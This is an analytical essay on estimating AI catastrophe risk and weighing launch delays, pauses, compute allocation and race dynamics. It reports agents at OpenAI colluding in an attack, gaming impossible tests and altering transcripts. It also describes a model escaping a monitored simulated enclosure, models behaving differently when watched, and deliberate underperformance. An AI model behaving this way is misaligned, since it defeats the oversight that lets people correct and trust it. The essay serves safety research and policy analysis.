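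In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

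A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of the 1,321 researchers who got this version of the question.

| Survey | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5 percent, mean 16.2 percent |
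| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, with no new safeguards | Mean 21.5 percent |
| The same | The same, with practical, cost-effective safeguards | Mean 12 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | More than 10 percent of humanity killed, by 2100, slow AI progress | Median 2 percent |
| The same | The same, rapid AI progress | Median 10 percent |

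None of these questions is about a single launch, and much of the difference between the answers comes from the wording. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, but it would fall far below the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold. The institute's median expert gave a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that meets that threshold by 2030, even with rapid progress.

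Survey estimates of risk also depend on who answers. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be unusually worried about them, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40 to 60 percent.

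Experts also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Track records don't resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked a 2022 tournament and found that forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risk.

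A risk-neutral developer that trusts ten experts equally should use their average estimate rather than the median. If nine say 1 percent and one says 30 percent, the median is 1 percent but the average is 3.9 percent. Likewise, if the developer itself thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 8 percent, it should act as if the risk were 3.5 percent. One careless answer can distort an average, though, so the developer should first ask the person who said 30 percent for their reasons.

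The surveys don't show that 2 percent is wrong for a particular system, because their 10 percent figure covers the rest of the century and includes misuse and many later systems. But given that figure, the developer should explain why its own system is so much safer, especially when Amodei, the head of a leading company, is also worried. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, he has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25 percent.

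### What investigators found after the Hugging Face attack

Evidence from the system itself should be more useful than a survey. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that developers can learn a lot from current models, but that it is hard to be sure of what they have learned.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack. Many had been given tasks in a security test that were accidentally impossible, and they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. In their written reasoning, they recognized that the attack was outside their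 assignment.

A developer that tests one agent at a time could miss this kind of behavior. When the attack began, 533 agents had already been in contact with the group for some hours, and more than 90 percent of them soon took part.

The investigators also had trouble trusting the records. Agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. All the alterations the investigators found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out having missed others. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. Those agents made mistakes and ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents doing the analysis lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

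The incident is weak evidence about how often a released system would misbehave. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran without some of their usual safeguards. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

An attack during testing can still reveal a flaw in a safety argument. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether an argument correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. Suppose a developer's argument implied a 1 percent chance of an attack during testing, but the chance would be 20 percent if the argument were flawed. After an attack, the chance of a flaw rises from 10 to 69 percent, and the launch risk rises from 3.8 to about 14 percent. If the argument had already allowed for such an attack, the estimate would barely change.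 A developer should therefore write down what its argument predicts before it sees the results.

### Systems that are harder to monitor

Developers often use one AI to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring the reasoning as promising but imperfect, and warns that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

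AI systems do seem to be getting harder to monitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

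The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The article also describes a test in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 made an attempt in the weakest enclosure, it escaped undetected 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

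The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64 percent of the runs and escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. The result is a reason not to rely on one monitor, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would try to escape without being asked.

### When a system recognizes a test

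凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. A dangerous system that recognized a test could pass it by behaving well.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the system is dangerous, meaning that it would certainly cause a catastrophe if launched. Safe systems always pass a test for danger, and so do dangerous systems that recognize the test. The test catches 90 percent of the other dangerous systems.

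| Share of dangerous systems that recognize tests | Launch risk after one pass | Launch risk after many passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 percent | Almost 0 |
| Half | 1.1 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Nine in ten | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent |

If half of all dangerous systems would recognize the test, no number of passes can bring the risk below about 1 percent. More tests of the same kind would then add almost nothing, so the developer needs other evidence, such as tests the system can't distinguish from ordinary use or a way to read its aims from its internal workings.

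### The other side

As Amodei argues, researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023. For example, METR's investigators could study about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, which showed little sign of being disguised. Wide use of current models also provides evidence.

Some of this evidence is reassuring. AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's experts could still get past the safeguards of every system, but that the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*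 (2026) notes that models could deliberately underperform on tests when told to, but AISI had no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. These findings are a year old and predate the Hugging Face attack, so they are better evidence about the models of 2025 than about the next system.

Overestimating the risk also leads to deaths, because people die during an unnecessary wait. If the true risk is 2 percent but the developer believes it is 4 percent, it waits two years instead of one. The expected loss rises by 0.26 percent of humanity, or about 21 million people. The table compares this with the opposite mistake, believing the risk is 2 percent when it is higher. As before, research halves the risk each year and only people alive now count.

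| Size of the error | Extra loss if the estimate is too high (percent of humanity) | Extra loss if it is too low (percent of humanity) |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Fourfold | 0.77 | 1.48 |
| Eightfold | 1.4 | 4.7 |

Underestimating the risk by a factor of two is about as bad as overestimating it by a factor of two, so a developer that is sure its estimate is roughly right has little reason to round it up. But large underestimates do much more damage than large overestimates, so the case for acting as if the risk were above 2 percent is strongest when the developer can't rule out that the true figure is 10 or 20 percent.

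The developer must also avoid making the same correction twice. If its staff have already allowed for flaws in their argument in reaching 2 percent, another allowance would make the figure too high. In a large company, this can easily happen unnoticed. If the researchers double a 2 percent estimate to be safe, and then their manager and the board each double it again, it becomes 16 percent, and the developer waits four years instead of one.

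## How much safety a delay buys

A developer that knew its launch risk exactly would still need to know how quickly research can lower it. The worked example assumes that safety research halves the risk every year. That rate is a guess, because nobody has measured safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers launch risk.

The table shows how the answer for the 2 percent system changes with the guess. As before, it uses today's death rate and counts only people alive now.

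| Share of the risk removed each year | Best wait | Launch risk after the wait (percent) | Total expected loss (percent of humanity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | None | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 40 percent | 7 months | 1.5 | 1.93 |
| 50 percent | 10 months | 1.1 | 1.76 |
| 64 percent | 12 months | 0.7 | 1.48 |
| 94 percent | 9 months | 0.3 | 0.81 |

If research removes less than about 32 percent of the risk a year, the developer should launch at once. Above that rate, the developer should wait, though never more than a year, and the faster research removes risk, the more the wait reduces it.

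### State hazard and step hazard

The worked example also assumes that the unlaunched system does no harm during the wait. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger that help test this assumption. State hazard is the danger from a model of a given capability while it exists. It builds up over time, because each month gives the model another chance to escape or act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capabilities advance, however long the advance takes.

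Suppose a company needs 18 months to reach AGI at full speed. Its models carry an average state hazard of 0.1 percent a month, and all the advances together add a step hazard of 2 percent, for a total of 3.8 percent. At half speed, the company takes 36 months. The state hazard doubles to 3.6 percent and the step hazard stays at 2 percent, so the total rises to 5.6 percent. Going slower makes the company safer only if the extra research cuts that total by more than about a third.

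In general, let F be capability, rising from 0 to 1, and let t′(F) be the number of months the company spends per unit of capability. If safety research achieves nothing, the total hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) · t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

where h is the state hazard per month and k is the step hazard per unit of capability. Going slower raises t′(F), which increases the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Safety knowledge shrinks both. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is almost equal to H when H is small.

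A final pause before launch has the same problem. In the first month of a pause, research lowers the 2 percent launch risk by about 0.115 percentage points, while 0.063 percent of humanity dies of ordinary causes. The difference is about 0.05 points, so the pause is worth starting only if keeping the finished system unlaunched carries less than about a 0.05 percent chance of catastrophe a month. If the chance were 0.1 percent a month, the developer would do better to pause earlier, when it had only a weaker, less dangerous model to guard.

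### A risk cap and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models a regulator that wants to make two promises. It would cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI, and it would limit how late any level of capability may arrive so that a rival doesn't overtake. The regulator has to make both promises before it knows how productive safety research is.

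The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. A lab moving at full speed gets from the first to the second in 18 months. The lab gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research, and its total computing power doubles every six months. Better AIs speed up the research that produces the next ones, so the upper half of the capability range arrives in the last three months, along with three-quarters of the danger.

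Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S).

Each month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which compounds to 64 percent over a year, somewhat faster than in the worked example. Giving safety research all the computing power, 20 times its usual share, makes it only 2.7 times as fast. This is because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a lab also learns by studying the models it has deployed, and that the other half has diminishing returns.

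The cap in the main scenario is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent in total, and the limit on delay is 12 months. Whether a regulator can promise both comes down to a short calculation:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the cap. Research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. With all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
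3. Development may last 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. The work therefore fits.
4. If research were half as productive, the same work would take more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

The break-even point is 57 percent of the assumed productivity. Even if productivity is higher, a lab can't spend all 30 months on safety, because it also has to build the models.

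### Safety research first, development afterward

In Gan's solution, the lab spends the first 12 months putting all its computing power into safety research, leaving capabilities unchanged. It then develops capabilities as it would have at full speed, but a year later. Its computing power has quadrupled over that year, so the same development takes only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the lab spends the other seven-eighths on more safety research.

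This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. At the full assumed productivity, it is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The early years would be harder than that figure suggests, because customers get nothing for the first 30 months. A company with no sales for that long might not be able to keep buying chips, but Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the lab does. A regulator sure that productivity would be as high as assumed could choose a gentler version, with 7.5 months of learning followed by development with 39 percent of computing power going to customers. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of services,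 and an 8 percent risk would remain.

Research is most valuable at the start of the 18-month period because the early models are not very dangerous to keep and nearly all of the danger still lies ahead. Late in the period, the current model is so dangerous that keeping it adds more risk than research can remove. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good.

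This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to save the pause for the end, when researchers can study the real system. Gan tests a version of that idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and finds that a year's pause still works best at the beginning. If half of what researchers learn also stops working on the strongest models, the best start moves to month 9, and a pause then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45. But Bostrom's scenarios assume that research productivity jumps by a factor of 11 to 23 once AGI arrives. Gan's results are good evidence against delaying the pause for a modest improvement, but they don't rule out waiting for a jump that large.

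### Where the productivity figure comes from

Gan says the main inputs, including the 18 months, the 75 percent risk at full speed and the year of permitted delay, are not estimates but judgments taken from the AI Futures Project. The 8.3 percent a month comes from another judgment, that strict rules on risk would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and works out how productive research would have to be for the pause to reduce the risk that much.

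A 75 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent probability to 0.511. Keeping the first model for an extra year adds 0.018, so to lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent, research must cut the original hazard to 0.493, or 36 percent of its starting level, in 12 months.

The result is sensitive to the guess. If the AI Futures Project had said 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would give a productivity less than half as high, and no policy could meet both this cap and this deadline. We can't use the model to find out how much safety a year of delay adds, because someone's opinion about that is one of its inputs. But we can use it to work out what else a person with that opinion should believe.

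The assumed 75 percent risk at full speed matters less. Gan reran the model with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and lowered the risk cap in proportion. The minimum productivity stayed at 57 percent of the assumed value each time, because research still had to remove the same share of the risk.

### Six rules compared

Most of the rules that Gan compares come from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its options are a temporary pause in improving frontier models, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research (for example, 70 and 25 percent), a ban on using models less than nine months old for AI research, and a cap on risk of perhaps 1 percent per company per month. Gan adds a pause in which the idle computing power goes to safety research, and a minimum share for safety research that is taken only from customers' computing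 power.

The table shows how far each rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent. Gan adjusts each rule to cause at most a year of delay, except the last, which causes none.

| Rule | Fall in risk at the assumed productivity (percentage points) | Fall in risk at a quarter of that productivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 |
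| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Monthly risk cap | 10.5 | −24.5 (a rise) |
| Only older models may help with research | 6.8 | −12.1 (a rise) |
| Minimum share for safety research, taken from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 |

The first two rules do well because they move a lot of computing power into safety research early. The two pauses are the same length, but the one that funds safety research lowers the risk more than four times as much. The risk cap and the rule about older models mostly slow development late, when the models are already dangerous and each extra month adds a lot of state hazard.

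The risk cap does surprisingly poorly for the only rule that limits risk directly, because it limits the risk in each month and not the total. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, which is higher than the risk at full speed. The version in the table also only slows the lab down whenever it reaches the cap. The policy of doing safety research first respects the same cap and leaves far less risk, so the result depends heavily on how a lab complies.

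A regulator that caps risk must also be able to measure it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and might end up approving dangerous development. Lifland and colleagues still consider a risk cap the ideal in the long run, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but they agree that it needs more preparation than the other options. Computing power is easier to measure, although auditors would have to tell safety research from capability research. Lifland and colleagues suggest making companies publish the code and results of their safety work, so that a company would gain little by disguising capability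 research as safety research.

If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by about 5 points in Gan's scenario, and the rule about older models raises it by about 17. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by almost 5 points, because the lab has more computing power when it resumes and so spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. This benefit depends on step hazard being the same for a fast advance as for a slow one, but many people fear that a sudden leap after a pause would be more dangerous than steady progress.

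A developer may also be able to improve safety without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) considers a lab that shifts computing power from its customers to safety, mostly early on, without changing its capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. In both cases the total hazard roughly halves. If the same held for the 2 percent system, its launch risk would fall to about 1 percent. That is the same reduction as from the first year of waiting in the worked example, but without the deaths that a year's delay involves.

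### What current measures gain in time

The slowdowns that companies have adopted or proposed would cause delays of much less than a year. The table gives estimates of how long each would delay a milestone. The last column shows how much that delay would lower a 2 percent launch risk if research halves the risk every year.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Fall in launch risk (percentage points) |
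|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 0.01 |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | 0.05 |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | 0.14 |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | 0.2 |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.4 to 0.5 |
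| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | 0.4 |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capability research | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | 1.0 |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock, the estimate for the 15 percent cap from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), and the rest from Lifland. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians from very wide ranges. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the 60- to 90-day waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

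Waiting periods help little while a lab's previous model is nearly as good as its new one. They help more against later milestones because AI is improving faster by then, so a two-month-old model is further behind the newest one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap on computing power to slow progress immediately and a waiting period to help more in the long run. They would combine the two if that were politically feasible.

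Postponing a pretraining run gains almost nothing because the lab's staff keep finding better algorithms, and the next run starts with all of them. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an algorithmic overhang and proposes restricting the use of a new model rather than its training. The lab can also use the idle chips for something else. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which shared Anthropic's announcement, wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be egregious, and that someone would probably blow the whistle. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

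Larsen and Dean explain that a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as computing power or labor, or makes a company use its inputs less efficiently. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power devoted to capability research from 64 percent to 19 percent, which frees a large amount for customers and some for safety work. A company that only reorders its projects keeps all of its inputs.

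However, delay is a poor measure of what Anthropic's six weeks achieved. The earlier calculation credited them with six weeks of extra research before launch, which is far too much if AGI arrives only a few days later than it would have. But the staff Anthropic moved to security and monitoring can lower launch risk even if AGI arrives at almost the same time. A waiting period can also do some good beyond the days it adds. Lifland and colleagues point out that keeping new models out of AI research postpones when a misaligned model could sabotage that research or pass its own aims to its successor. Gan's model does not include this benefit.

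### What safety research has achieved so far

Researchers made real progress in 2025 and 2026, though none of it is measured as a reduction in launch risk. The AI Security Institute's experts need increasingly more time to get around models' safety rules, which is good evidence that companies can make models harder to misuse. It is much weaker evidence about a system with the wrong aims, which could cause harm without anyone breaking its safeguards.

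Monitoring, by contrast, has become less effective, partly because newer models write down less of their reasoning. In Gan's model, this means some safety knowledge is losing its value as capabilities advance. If half of it were lost over the whole period, doing safety research first would require productivity about 7 percent above the assumed level to keep both promises. Without that loss, productivity 31 percent below the assumed level would be enough.

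AI might make safety research much faster. It made the work of METR's investigators much faster after the attack on Hugging Face, though they were somewhat less certain of their results.

If AI doubles the speed of both safety and capability research, the developer completes the same amount of safety work before the first system is ready, in half the time. The system becomes safer only if the developer holds back capabilities while AI continues to help with safety research. AI assistance is therefore a reason to think that a month of delay is worth more now than it was a few years ago, provided that researchers can trust the help.

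This evidence suggests that safety research works on current models, but that some of its findings soon go out of date. The evidence is too imprecise to show whether a year of research removes 25 or 64 percent of launch risk, or whether the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would be enough. Lifland doubts that it would be, even with AI speeding up the research.

If research reduces risk slowly, whether a developer should wait depends on how large the risk is at the start. Suppose research removes only a quarter of the risk each year. A developer facing a 2 percent risk should launch immediately. One facing a 50 percent risk should wait about ten years, even if it counts only people alive now, because removing a quarter of such a large risk is expected to save far more lives than are lost in a year of delay. Lifland wants a long halt, but slow research supports one only if the initial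 risk is also much greater than 2 percent.

Developers could learn more about safety productivity by testing the same safety method on each new generation of models. Suppose a monitor misses 10 percent of one model's attempts to escape and 30 percent of the next model's. The danger from missed attempts has tripled, so researchers need more than one and a half halvings to get back to where they were. Tests like this would show how fast one kind of knowledge goes out of date, though they would not reveal a system's aims. Better evidence could also reduce the loss from caution. In Gan's scenario, a regulator that can rule out only productivity below 69 percent of the assumed value must give up 13 percent of five-year services to keep the same two promises. If it could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, the loss would fall to 4.1 percent.

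## Whether competition makes caution pointless

So far the developer in the worked example has chosen its launch date as if nobody else could launch. If rivals are close behind, holding back may only change who launches a dangerous system.

The argument for staying ahead is that several companies could build the first system, and some take more care than others. If the most careful one stops, the rest continue, and one of them launches a more dangerous system a few months later. Everyone then faces a larger risk than if the careful developer had kept going. That developer also loses the advanced models it needs for safety research, and much of its influence over other companies and governments. On this argument, it should stay ahead and use the time its lead gives it for safety work at the end of development.

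Governments reason the same way. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a US Treasury official says that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view in *Against racing to AGI*, after setting it out carefully. Its supporters assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that who gets there first matters greatly, and that others are racing or soon will be. They add that a slowdown would also slow safety research, and that once AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a huge one.

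On these assumptions, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both race than if neither does.

### How likely the rival is to launch first

Waiting a year cuts the developer's own launch risk from 2 to 1 percent. Suppose a rival's system would carry a 10 percent risk, and let q be the chance that the rival launches during that year. If the developer waits, the total risk in percent is

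(1 − q) × 1 + q × 10 = 1 + 9q.

Launching today carries a 2 percent risk, so waiting lowers the total risk only if q is below one ninth, or about 11 percent. The last column of the table also includes the 0.76 percent of humanity that dies during the year.

| Rival's launch risk | Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe if q is below | Waiting lowers total expected deaths if q is below |
|---|---|---|
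| 3 percent | 50 percent | 12 percent |
| 5 percent | 25 percent | 6 percent |
| 10 percent | 11 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 20 percent | 5 percent | 1.3 percent |

These limits are demanding, which strengthens the argument for staying ahead. But the calculation assumes that a safe launch by the careful developer would stop the rival's dangerous one, perhaps because the first system helps people defend themselves. Being first helps only if it provides that protection. Suppose instead that the rival will launch in a year whatever happens. The total risk is then 11.8 percent if the careful developer launches today and 10.9 percent if it waits, so it should wait.

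A lead lets the developer wait without being overtaken, but a short one achieves little. Three months of research would cut the risk from 2 percent to about 1.7 percent. A fourth month would cut it by another 0.09 points, while a launch by the rival would add about 8 points, so waiting that month is worthwhile only if the rival has less than about a 1.1 percent chance of launching during it. Hurrying to gain the lead could also add more risk than the research then removes. If hurrying raised the launch risk to 2.5 percent, three months of research would only lower it to 2.1 percent, which is still above the original 2 percent.

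### Anthropic's changed commitments

Anthropic dropped a safety promise because of this argument in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. The policy, first published in 2023, had described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary, whatever competitors did.

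Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

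In the announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Tests had not shown clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- The US government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.
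- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks the old policy distorted the company's judgment, because staff knew that declaring a model dangerous could force a pause. He also doubts that pausing alone would persuade anyone while the evidence is ambiguous, since outsiders might see it as a false alarm. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone as a warning may someday be Anthropic's best option, but he opposes promising it in advance.

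The new policy makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary.
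- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first of these, a promise to use a lead for safety work, may never apply because the leading companies are so close together. The second stops applying if even one competitor is careless. In a close race with one careless competitor, neither requires Anthropic to wait. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which is an intention rather than a commitment.

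Many people thought Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company even if it later wanted to change course. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. A third commenter pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stand to become very rich from the company's public offering. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

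The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, but a later one let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, researchers at the institute GovAI, conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had always been conditional, though Anthropic let people believe otherwise. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to launch a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the change. But on balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

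Williams and Freund also argued that a company blaming competition should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Amodei's proposed law partly answers that criticism, although it came nine months later. The harm to trust is harder to repair. A company will stop for its rivals' sake only if it expects them to stop too, and this episode gave rivals a reason to trust less in what a careful company says it will do.

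### How enmity and numbers erode safety

Economists and philosophers have built several models of races to develop AGI. One of the first was *Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends that model.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity, so if e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

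Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. That gives the runner-up an expected payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its safety down to

s = Δ/e,

or by choosing full safety if Δ is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, so does the pressure on the leader, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

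More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The table gives the average chance of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 percent | 83 percent |
| 0.5 | 42 percent | 67 percent |
| 0.2 | 19 percent | 39 percent |

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can rise when teams know more about their position in the race. The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how much speed a team gives up for safety, which nobody has measured. The model's main weakness is that each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can respond to seeing a rival slow down.

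### When the catastrophe cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised 2026), David Tan considers two players who can each launch AGI at any time. The first to launch takes nearly the whole prize, but a catastrophe would harm both equally, no matter who caused it.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −10,000 to each player, and any launch has a 10 percent chance of causing one. A player who launches first can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10,000, or −910. If the rival launches first, the player gets no prize but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so the expected value is −1,000. Launching first is therefore better by 90. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the figures would be −9,910 and −10,000, and the difference would still be 90.

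Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Both players may launch even though each expects a loss and would be better off if nobody launched. He calls the conditions that lead to this outcome the "suicide region". The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because more launches have a negative expected value while the incentive to be first stays the same. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, since the prize for winning would remain.

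Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make a developer liable for the harm to both players, which in his model removes the suicide region. He argues that liability would deter a developer who can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable, even though nobody could collect after an extinction. Liability requires a court able to impose an enormous penalty on a company or government that may have just become the most powerful in the world. The other remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second is less of a disaster.

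The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if we assume that the rival will launch if the player doesn't. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already underway. If the rival might hold back, waiting might avoid the catastrophe altogether, so its size matters again.

### Rivals who can see each other stop

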